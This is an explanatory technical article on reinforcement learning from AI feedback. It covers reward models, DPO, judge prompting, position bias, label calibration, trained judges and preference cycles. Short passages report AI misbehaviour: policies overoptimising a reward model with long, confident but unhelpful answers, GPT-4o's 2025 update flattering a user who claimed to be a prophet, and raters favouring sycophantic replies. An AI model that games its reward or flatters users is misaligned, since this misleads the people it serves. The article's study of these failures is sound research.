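# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and its iterative variants

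## Background: training a language model on preferences

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a family of methods for training a language model on preferences between its answers, where the preferences come from another language model or from the same one. It developed from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people provide the preferences, and it uses most of the same techniques. In iterative RLAIF, the model being trained writes new answers in each round, the judging model compares them, and training continues on the new preferences. RLHF and RLAIF are both part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text from a very large corpus.

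The basic unit of data is one prompt with two candidate answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on the responses of 21 language models. In the example, a user asked who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". OpenAI's GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and suggested checking a current source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, which was an easy choice because Zuma had left office in 2018. Other choices, such as between two letters of condolence, are a matter of taste. A person makes these choices in RLHF, while a model, called the judge, makes them in RLAIF.

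### Supervised fine-tuning

After pretraining, a language model continues text, which is different from answering questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model built on the same base, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

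Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate them. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the example response to it, $D$ the dataset of such pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the dataset. The model has parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it writes $y$ given $x$. The loss falls as the example responses become more probable. Seen this way, a language model is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and researchers call it the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

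SFT needs somebody to write good responses. Liu and colleagues observe that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct text to copy. Lambert adds that SFT works token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word) and only gives the model text to imitate. A comparison covers the whole response and also gives the model an example to avoid.

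The argument that comparing answers is easier than writing them applies to people, but Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that the reverse may be true for a language model. The model has to process both answers to compare them, which can take more computation than writing one. Models are also often better at producing answers than at grading them. The case for using comparisons instead of demonstrations therefore doesn't automatically apply to RLAIF.

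### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF starts from the SFT model and has three steps. First, the model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and people mark the better one. Developers then use those comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any single response a score. Finally, they train the policy to write responses that score highly.

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

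$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The score of a response is $r(x,y)$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores are each preferred half the time. A response that scores one point higher than the other is preferred 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher is preferred 95% of the time. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score can't be interpreted without another to compare it with.

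The reward model's parameters, written $\phi$, come from minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log\sigma(m_\phi)\big],\qquad m_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l).$$

Here $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison, $y_l$ the one that lost, and $m_\phi$ the winner's lead in score, while $D$ is now the dataset of comparisons. If the reward model puts the winner two points ahead, that pair adds about 0.13 to the loss. If it puts the loser two points ahead, the pair adds about 2.13. In practice the reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Developers commonly make just one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

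The third step trains the policy $\pi$ on the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the policy's responses to prompts from $D$. The second term penalizes the policy for diverging from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the prompts and the policy's responses to them. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and large when the policy often generates responses that are improbable under the reference model. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

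*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty in 2026, according to Lambert. The standard algorithm in the early systems was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the policy, scores them, and shifts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable, with a cap on the size of each update.

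### The exact solution, and a shortcut

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove that $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective, we write out the KL term and collect the logarithms, which turns the objective for one prompt into $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second has its maximum, zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$.

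The new policy is therefore the reference model with its probabilities reweighted according to reward. Suppose the reference writes answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and B scores one point higher. With $\beta=1$, the best policy writes B 40% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$ that rises to 65%, and with $\beta=0.1$ to more than 99.9%. A rare response can become the usual one if its reward is large compared with $\beta$, which is desirable only if the reward is accurate, but a response that the reference would never write stays at zero probability whatever its score.

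Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. PPO approaches the solution by trial and error instead. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round the sum, which they named direct preference optimisation (DPO). Write $g(x,y)$ for the logarithm of the ratio $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and solve the equation above for the reward:

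$$r(x,y)=\beta\,g(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss, with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and $g_\theta$ for the log-ratio that results, gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g_\theta(x,y_w)-g_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

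$g_\theta(x,y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable a response has become since training began. The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and the pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly have the largest effect on the parameter updates. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

DPO's simplicity has drawbacks. The loss depends only on the margin between winner and loser, and Lambert notes that in practice both often become less probable, the loser more so. The lost probability moves to other responses, possibly ones that nobody compared. He also reports that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, though it is still widely used by developers of leading models because it is easy to run.

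### On-policy data and overoptimisation

Training data is on-policy when the current policy generates it. PPO uses on-policy data because it samples responses from the policy as it trains. Basic DPO uses off-policy data because its response pairs come from the SFT model or other models and stay fixed while the policy changes.

PPO has a similar problem with its reward model. PPO samples new responses as it trains, but the reward model learned from comparisons of earlier ones. As the policy changes, the reward model scores text less and less like the text it learned from. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) calls such a reward model "stale". One remedy is to sample new responses between rounds and have them judged.

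A poor reward model does more damage in training than its average error suggests. Liu and colleagues explain that optimisation moves the policy toward the highest-scoring responses, which include those whose scores most exceed their real worth. Overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher measured reward still means better responses. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns higher rewards even on new prompts, but those rewards no longer reflect what its designers wanted. Long, confident but unhelpful answers are a typical symptom.

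Lambert reproduces an early measurement from Anthropic. Its researchers split a set of human comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against the first model and checked its progress with the second. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second.

That design catches errors peculiar to one reward model, but not faults in the labels themselves. If the raters in both halves were too fond of flattery, both scores would keep rising together. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so agreeable that it endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. Lambert thinks preference data that gives too much weight to being supportive can reinforce this kind of behaviour.

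### What RLAIF changes

In the notation of Liu and colleagues, RLAIF replaces the human comparison probability $P_{\text{human}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$ with an AI proxy, $P_{\text{AI}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$. The steps after labeling can stay the same, because the formulas for the Bradley-Terry loss, the KL penalty, the exact solution and the DPO loss don't specify whether a human or an AI made the comparison.

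Training therefore moves the policy toward whatever the judge prefers, which leaves room for two kinds of error. The reward model may mispredict the judge's preferences, especially on responses unlike those the judge has compared, and the judge's preferences may differ from what people want. Collecting new samples and verdicts can reduce the first error but not the second, because the verdicts come from the same judge.

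Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't reduce bias. RLAIF makes more labels affordable because, by his figures, a comparison costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a strong model.

The name RLAIF comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues), which Anthropic published in December 2022. In this first version, a model labelled responses for harmlessness by comparing them against a short list of written principles, but people still provided the labels for helpfulness. One reward model learned from both sets of labels.

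Researchers have since used the name in a narrow and a broad sense. For Lee and colleagues, ordinary RLAIF means fitting a reward model to AI labels and then running reinforcement learning against it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also includes asking a model for the reward directly. Sharma and colleagues extend the name to DPO on AI labels. DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning, because the policy does not try out responses or receive rewards for them during training, and Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, describe it as free of reinforcement learning. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) still uses the broad sense. It defines RLAIF as alignment in which AI-generated preferences are the primary signal, and its own method is a variant of DPO.

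An experiment on any of these methods needs a baseline, the model or method to which the new one is compared. Lee and colleagues used the SFT model as their baseline and reported win rates, the share of comparisons in which human evaluators preferred one model's response to the other's. A win rate of 50% is a tie. Win rates depend on the baseline as well as on the new method. Sharma and colleagues found that RLAIF beat SFT on answers from GPT-3.5, but not SFT on answers from the stronger GPT-4. When RLAIF is itself the baseline for a newer method, the result depends on which version of RLAIF the experimenters ran, which judge they used, and whether they sampled responses once or in every round.

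## How a model produces preference labels

The judge in RLAIF can be an ordinary language model with no special training for the task. Developers put two responses into a prompt, ask which is better, and read the answer from the model's next-token probabilities. Lee and colleagues did this with PaLM 2, a family of Google models in several sizes, and published their prompts.

### From prompt to number

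The prompt opens with a preamble, which can be short or long. The short version describes the model as an expert rater of summaries and asks it to output 1 or 2 for the better one. The long version resembles the instructions given to human raters and defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A few solved examples may follow, each with a text, two summaries and the correct choice. The prompt ends with the text and the two summaries to judge, followed by "Preferred Summary=", so that the natural next token is "1" or "2".

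The judge doesn't need to write that token. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so Lee and colleagues take the log-probabilities of "1" and "2", written $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, ignore all other tokens, and rescale the two with the softmax function:

$$P(1)=\frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}=\sigma(\ell_1-\ell_2).$$

The softmax over the two log-probabilities is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model, so only the difference between them matters. Suppose response A is in position 1, and the judge assigns a probability of 0.60 to "1", 0.22 to "2", and 0.18 to everything else. The log-probabilities of "1" and "2" are −0.51 and −1.51. The difference is 1.0 in A's favor, which the softmax converts to a preference of 0.73 for A.

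Lee and colleagues then put the same pair to the judge with the order reversed, because language models often favour a response for where it stands in the prompt. Suppose that A, now in position 2, trails by 0.2. Its probability is $\sigma(-0.2)=0.45$. The label is the average of the two readings:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.73+0.45)=0.59.$$

A label that gives a probability instead of a plain verdict is called a soft label. Here it shows a mild preference for A, although the judge favoured the response in position 1 both times.

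Let $q$ be the log-probability advantage A gets from its content, and $b$ the advantage a response gets from being in position 1. Then $q+b=1.0$ in the first order and $q-b=-0.2$ in the second, so $q=0.4$ and $b=0.6$, and position had a larger effect than content. The average still favors A, but a strong position bias weakens the label. With the same $q$ and a $b$ of 5, the probabilities of A in the two orders are 0.996 and 0.010, which average to 0.503, so a reward model would learn almost nothing from that pair.

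Small judges do show biases this large. Lee and colleagues counted how often a judge contradicted itself by choosing the same position after the two responses were swapped. PaLM 2 L, the largest judge, did so for 18% of pairs, the smaller PaLM 2 S for 21%, and PaLM 2 XS for 56%. When PaLM 2 XS repeated its position, it chose position 2 in 99% of cases. A judge choosing at random would also repeat its position half the time, but would split those cases evenly between the two positions. PaLM 2 S also leaned towards position 2, while PaLM 2 L leaned towards position 1, so developers can't assume a direction and correct for it in advance.

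Judging each pair in both orders is still common. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests how well models can compare websites by using them, judges every pair twice, with the positions swapped the second time.

### Principles as instructions

The preamble defines what "better" means. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues wrote it as a set of principles. They showed the judge a conversation, a principle and two responses marked (A) and (B), ended the prompt with "The answer is:", and compared the log-probabilities of (A) and (B). One principle is to choose the less harmful response, favoring the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

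"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" uses 16 principles, many of them similar, and draws one at random for each comparison. Each principle therefore produced about 11,400 of the 182,831 harmlessness labels. The paper reports that the reward model behaved more robustly than when a single principle produced all the labels, but it bases this on inspection and gives no measurement. The claim is plausible because a quirk in the wording of one principle affects only about a sixteenth of the labels. The reward model is also not told which principle produced which label, so it learns something close to the average of their labels.

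Developers can change the labels by editing the principles, whereas human raters would need new instructions and have to label again. When some of the trained models became preachy, Bai and colleagues reworded principles to steer the judge away from accusatory or over-reactive responses, which seemed to help.

When only one principle is drawn for each pair, the label doesn't reflect the other fifteen. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) instead had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo compare each pair once for each of a dozen narrow qualities, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness, and trained a separate reward model on each set of labels. Their combined score predicted human choices better than a single reward model trained on Constitutional AI-style labels. A set built on GPT-2-medium did slightly better than a single reward model built on Llama 2 7B, which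 has about twenty times as many parameters. The method of combining the scores made little difference.

Judging each quality separately takes a dozen judgments per pair, where Bai and colleagues needed one, but it lets developers see which quality decided a comparison and reweight the qualities without labeling anything again. When Williams fitted the weights to human choices, sycophancy got the opposite sign to every other quality, because the raters had tended to prefer the more flattering response. A developer who disagrees with the raters on this can set that weight by hand.

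### Soft, hard and clamped labels

A hard label records only the winner, as 1 or 0. The reward model's loss from the previous section assumes labels of that kind. For a soft label $p$, the probability that the first response is better, the loss for one pair becomes

$$-\big[\,p\,\log\sigma(\Delta)+(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the first response's score minus the second's. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, or $\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The label therefore sets a target for the gap between the two scores. A label of 0.59 asks for a gap of 0.36, and a label of 0.99 for a gap of 4.6. A hard label has no finite target, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The reward model gets the same push to separate two nearly equal responses as to separate a good answer from a terrible one.

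Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. They attribute this to the judge's probabilities being fairly well calibrated, meaning that roughly 70% of its verdicts with 70% confidence were correct. They checked the calibration on comparisons with known answers.

The judge's probabilities become poorly calibrated when it writes out its reasoning first. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, often improves the verdicts, but the reasoning usually ends by naming the winner. The probability at the answer token is then near 0 or 1, even when the decision was close. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured the effect in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using a scale where verdicts run from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o chose between two responses from the public test set RewardBench, the standard deviation of its verdicts averaged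 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 with it.

Bai and colleagues dealt with this by clamping the probabilities, lowering any above 0.6 to 0.6 and raising any below 0.4 to 0.4. Nearly all the labels made after reasoning lay outside that range, so they became either 0.4 or 0.6. The clamp kept the target gap between two scores to at most 0.41, whereas a probability of 0.99 would have required a gap eleven times as large. Without a clamp, the trained models drifted towards more extreme responses, and a looser clamp at 0.2 and 0.8 helped only slightly.

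Clamping limits the effect of false confidence, but it can't recover the information lost in the reasoning, so a clear win and a narrow one both come out as 0.6. To keep more of the judge's uncertainty, Wang and colleagues tried averaging over all its possible verdicts, weighted by probability, instead of taking the most probable one. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 tests, which covered four judges and included scoring responses as well as choosing between them. The worked label above shows why, since counting its two readings as verdicts gives a tie, with one vote for each response, while averaging their probabilities favours A.

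Whether written reasoning helps depends on the judge. In the same experiments, GPT-4o picked the better of two RewardBench responses 90.5% of the time without written reasoning and 88.6% with it. Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so 68.6% of the time without reasoning and 74.2% with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts at once is hard for a small model, so it gains more from working through the problem than it loses in the probabilities.

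### How often the labels match human choices

Lee and colleagues compared their labels with human ones on three tasks: summaries of Reddit posts, helpful replies and harmless replies. For each task they took 3,000 to 4,000 pairs of responses that people had already compared, and counted how often the judge assigned the higher probability to the response the human rater had chosen. The table gives PaLM 2 L's agreement with the raters for some of the prompts tested.

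| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short preamble | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short preamble, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short preamble, written reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed preamble | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed preamble, written reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

With samples of this size, each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 or 0.8 points, so differences of a few tenths mean little. Prompt wording changed agreement by two or three points at most, and no prompt was best for all three tasks. Solved examples helped with harmlessness but not with the other two tasks. On summaries, eight examples with the detailed preamble lowered agreement to 69.8%. To check whether they had chosen bad examples, Lee and colleagues tried ten others, one at a time, and none beat the prompt without examples. They guess that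 the judge could already do the task and the examples interfered.

The OpenAI researchers who collected the dataset reported that human raters agree with one another on this kind of summary 73 to 77% of the time, so a judge with 78.0% agreement looks about as good as a second human. This may overrate the judge, because Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs for which the human rater had been highly confident, which are presumably easier. They did not filter the two dialogue tasks this way, and agreement there was six to nine points lower.

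The size of the judge mattered far more than the prompt. On summaries, agreement with human preferences fell from 78.0% with PaLM 2 L to 73.8% with PaLM 2 S and 62.7% with PaLM 2 XS. Guessing would give 50%. Position bias is part of the reason, as PaLM 2 XS changed its choice on more than half of the pairs when the order of the summaries was swapped. Even small differences in agreement can affect the trained policy. In 59% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a policy trained on the 78.0% labels to those of one trained on the 76.1% labels.

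Bai and colleagues had found the same trend with model size in 2022. They tested models on 438 comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They had written about half of these to be harder than their earlier ones. Larger models chose the right response more often, and writing out their reasoning improved their accuracy considerably. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, came close to the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

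Lee and colleagues found that sampling several chains of reasoning and averaging the results made the labels worse. In their standard procedure, the judge always chose the most probable next token when writing its reasoning, and agreement reached 78.0%. To get 16 different rationales for the same pair, they had the judge choose tokens at random, using a setting called temperature to control how random the choices were. Agreement fell to 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3 and to 72.8% at 1.0, the highest they tried. Four samples did about as badly as sixteen, so the problem was the quality of the rationales, not their number. In one example, a rationale written at a temperature of 1.0 credited the wrong summary with mentioning that some adopted kittens had been diagnosed with a Giardia infection.

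Averaging rationales can also help. Bai and colleagues got a small improvement from averaging five, and judge models from 2025 improved by averaging 32.

### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs about $0.06 and a human label $0.67. They based the AI figure on OpenAI's 2023 prices for GPT-4, which were $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written. The prompt for a pair of summaries, with the detailed preamble, took 830 tokens, and the written reasoning took another 61. Labeling a pair once therefore costs just under three cents, and labeling it again with the summaries in reverse order doubles that. For the human label, they applied Google's price of about $0.11 per 50 words to the 304 words of an average post with its two summaries.

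The estimate excludes the cost of training raters and setting up a judge, and it assumes crowdworkers, who cost less than specialists. Nearly nine-tenths of the AI cost was for text that the judge read, most of it the preamble, post and summaries, which it read twice to cancel the position bias. Prices have since fallen considerably. Lambert's more recent figure is less than a cent for a strong model, which makes it affordable to have the judge read each pair several times or to use a larger judge. A larger judge is especially cheap in one-round RLAIF, because the judge labels the data once and is not used during the reinforcement learning.

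### Judges trained to reason

Since 2025, several groups have trained models specifically to judge. *JudgePanel* (2026) lists JudgeLRM, Think-J, CompassJudger-2 and J1 among the judges trained with reinforcement learning. In this training, the judge sees pairs of responses for which the better one is known, reasons at length before giving its verdict, and receives a reward when the verdict is right.

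The known answers need not come from people. For J1, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta built 22,000 pairs of responses automatically. In the 5,000 pairs for mathematics problems, the worse response reached a wrong answer. For the other 17,000, which used ordinary requests from users, they had a model alter the request and answer the altered version, so the worse response was fluent but answered a slightly different question. They trained the judge with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several outputs for the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable.

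The reward also included a defence against position bias. The judge saw every pair in both orders and earned a reward only if it was right both times. A judge that always picks position 1 is right in only one of the two orders, so it earns nothing, whereas it would earn half the maximum if each order were scored separately.

Whitehouse and colleagues tested J1 on two collections of pairs. In one, the better response is objectively correct, such as the right solution to a mathematics problem. The other holds about 10,000 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. J1 training raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 65.7% to 72.9% on the objective pairs and from 65.9% to 66.3% on the users' choices.

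Other judges of that time did about equally well on the users' choices. GPT-4o agreed with the users 67.1% of the time, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini 65.7%, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, 68.0%. On the objective pairs, DeepSeek-R1 reached 76.5%. Reasoning evidently helps a judge find errors, but it helps much less with predicting which of two acceptable answers a person will like. Part of the remaining disagreement must come from differences among the users, so no judge could have reached 100%. These figures are not comparable with the 78% that Lee and colleagues measured on a filtered set of summaries.

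Averaging 32 sampled verdicts raised the 70B version of J1 from 66.3% to 67.0% on the users' choices and from 72.9% to 73.7% on the objective pairs. These gains are small for 32 times the computation. Whitehouse and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, the setting that had lowered PaLM 2 L's score by five points. One likely reason for the difference is that J1 had been trained with reinforcement learning on its own reasoning, sampled in the same way.

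*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the usual reward for training such judges depends only on the final verdict and gives every token of the reasoning the same credit. The reward does not directly depend on which criteria the judge chose or how it weighed them. A judge can therefore earn full reward for picking the right response for a bad reason, and the same reason may lead it to pick the wrong response in the next pair.

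Researchers also train judges to imitate a stronger judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the assessments of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as correct. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on its assessments of responses. Before this training, the Qwen3 models agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely when they reasoned first than when they answered at once, except for the smallest, which often skipped the reasoning even when asked for it. Fine-tuning raised agreement substantially and much reduced the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges.

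When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies against both kinds of judge, the results differed sharply, even though the judges had similar agreement scores. The agreement test used responses that existed before training began, and a policy soon stops writing responses like those as it trains. Similar agreement scores are therefore not enough reason for a developer to save money by using the judge that doesn't reason.

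### Preference cycles

A judge model's preferences can be inconsistent even when it labels most pairs correctly. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking fits all three preferences. Researchers call this a preference cycle.

A reward model can't represent a cycle of preferences because it gives each response a single score. Suppose the labeler prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and a reward model is trained only on these three hard labels. The score differences A minus B, B minus C and C minus A always add up to zero, and the loss is lowest when all three are zero, so the reward model learns to give A, B and C the same score. DPO has the same limitation because its loss also uses the Bradley-Terry model.

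In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how common cycles are. They had judges compare all six pairs of four responses to each prompt, then counted the prompts with at least one cycle. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced cycles for 5.0% of prompts and DeepSeek-V3.2 for 8.2%. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle for 62.5% of prompts, since only 24 of the 64 possible sets of verdicts fit a ranking. Rates vary with the material. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 for violations of transitivity, the rule that verdicts must not form cycles.

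Earlier work reviewed in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) found that cycles are more frequent when the items are close in quality. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that voting theory has long predicted this for nearly equal alternatives. RLAIF is exposed to the problem because its pairs are usually two answers from one policy to the same prompt, and these are often about equally good.

A judge that rarely produces cycles can still be inaccurate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested several sets of judging instructions on Qwen3-32B. Instructions to declare a tie whenever in doubt cut cycles to 2.3% of prompts, but the judge then identified the better response only 76.8% of the time. With the most accurate instructions, it identified the better response 85.7% of the time and produced cycles for 6.7% of prompts. A judge that declares fewer ties gives more correct verdicts but also has more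 chances to contradict itself.

One way to repair a judge's inconsistent verdicts is to use the verdicts that agree with one another to find those that don't. Suppose the true order of five responses, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, E, and a judge gets nine of the ten pairs right but prefers E to B. Counting wins minus losses gives A a score of 4, B and C 0, and D and E −2, so the one mistake ties B with C and D with E.

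The algorithm can find the wrong verdict, E's win over B, without knowing the true order. That verdict belongs to two three-way cycles, one through C and one through D, while every other verdict belongs to at most one. The algorithm approximates the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts, here A, B, C, D, E, and deletes the verdicts that conflict with it. Without E's win over B, the scores are 4, 1, 0, −2 and −3, which put all five responses in the right order. These scores then serve as rewards.

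Liu, Zhang and colleagues justify the deletions with a simple noise model in which each verdict is independently correct with probability $p$. Under this model, an error that reverses two responses far apart in the ranking appears in roughly $p/(1-p)$ times as many cycles as a correct verdict, or about 4 times as many when $p$ is 0.8. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses, 85% of the deleted verdicts were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts. Training typically uses smaller groups, which offer fewer cross-checks. When a group has only three responses and they form a cycle, the method has no basis for choosing which verdict to delete.

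The repair helped the trained policy modestly. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the policy scored 52.9 with the repair and 51.6 with plain win rates as the reward. With HodgeRank, an older method that fits scores to all the verdicts by least squares, it scored 52.5. Results varied by about one point from run to run. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes other remedies, including refining the preferences until they are transitive and combining the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts. The paper's own method pools several judges and estimates how reliable each one is on each comparison.

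All this assumes that cycles are noise around one true ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open-weight models. They asked each model to compare every pair from a set of 50 items many times, using four wordings of the question and presenting each pair in both orders. A model that has one score for each item and adds independent noise must follow a rule: if it picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Every model broke this rule on every task by more than chance allows, even when the wording and order stayed fixed.

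One proposal is that a model holds several rankings, each consistent in itself, and that any single answer draws on one of them. Voting theory explains how this produces cycles. Suppose a judge ranks the responses A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. Two-thirds of the time it prefers A to B, and it prefers B to C and C to A equally often, so its majority preferences form a cycle. Deleting a verdict to break the cycle removes a real preference and leaves the reward model with an order that the judge holds only some of the time.

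The evidence for several rankings is mixed. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the best fit used just one ranking, so something else must have caused the violations there. The items were also unlike those in RLAIF: cities to compare by population, isotopes by half-life, jokes, and people in a traffic dilemma. More readings of each pair would help distinguish the two explanations for a particular judge, because averaging them removes a cycle caused by noise around a single ranking but not one caused by several rankings.

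## One round of RLAIF, and how it compares with human feedback

In one-round RLAIF, developers collect the judge's labels only once, before they train the policy. This was the standard form of RLAIF in 2023 and 2024, and the form tested in the best-known comparison with human feedback.

### From labels to a trained policy

In the standard pipeline, developers sample two responses to each prompt from the SFT model, have the judge label every pair, fit a reward model to the labels, and train the policy against the reward model. Lee and colleagues skipped the sampling step and used pairs from datasets that people had already labeled. They had about 92,000 pairs of summaries and more than 40,000 pairs for each of two dialogue tasks. The judge labeled the same pairs, so the researchers could train one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels with no other difference in the data.

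As the previous section showed, a soft label sets a target for the gap between two scores. The gradient of the loss shows how training reaches it. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, write the gradient for one pair as

$$\nabla_\phi \ell = \big(\sigma(\Delta)-p\big)\,\nabla_\phi \Delta,$$

where $p$ is the label and $\Delta$ the first score minus the second. The size and direction of the update depend on how far the reward model's prediction $\sigma(\Delta)$ is from the label. Take the label of 0.59 from the worked example. If the two scores start out equal, the reward model predicts 0.50, which is too low, and the update widens the gap. If the gap has grown to 1.0, the prediction is 0.73 and the update narrows it. The two forces balance at a gap of about 0.36, or 0.37 if the label isn't rounded first.

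Lee and colleagues note that this is a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the output probabilities of another. The cross-entropy loss for a pair equals the entropy of the label, which is fixed, plus the KL divergence from the label to the reward model's prediction. Minimising the loss therefore brings the reward model's predictions as close as possible to the judge's labels. A reward model that scores both responses equally has a loss of 0.693. For a label of 0.99 the loss can fall from there to 0.056, but for a label of 0.59 it can only fall to 0.677, so labels near 0.5 teach the reward model very little.

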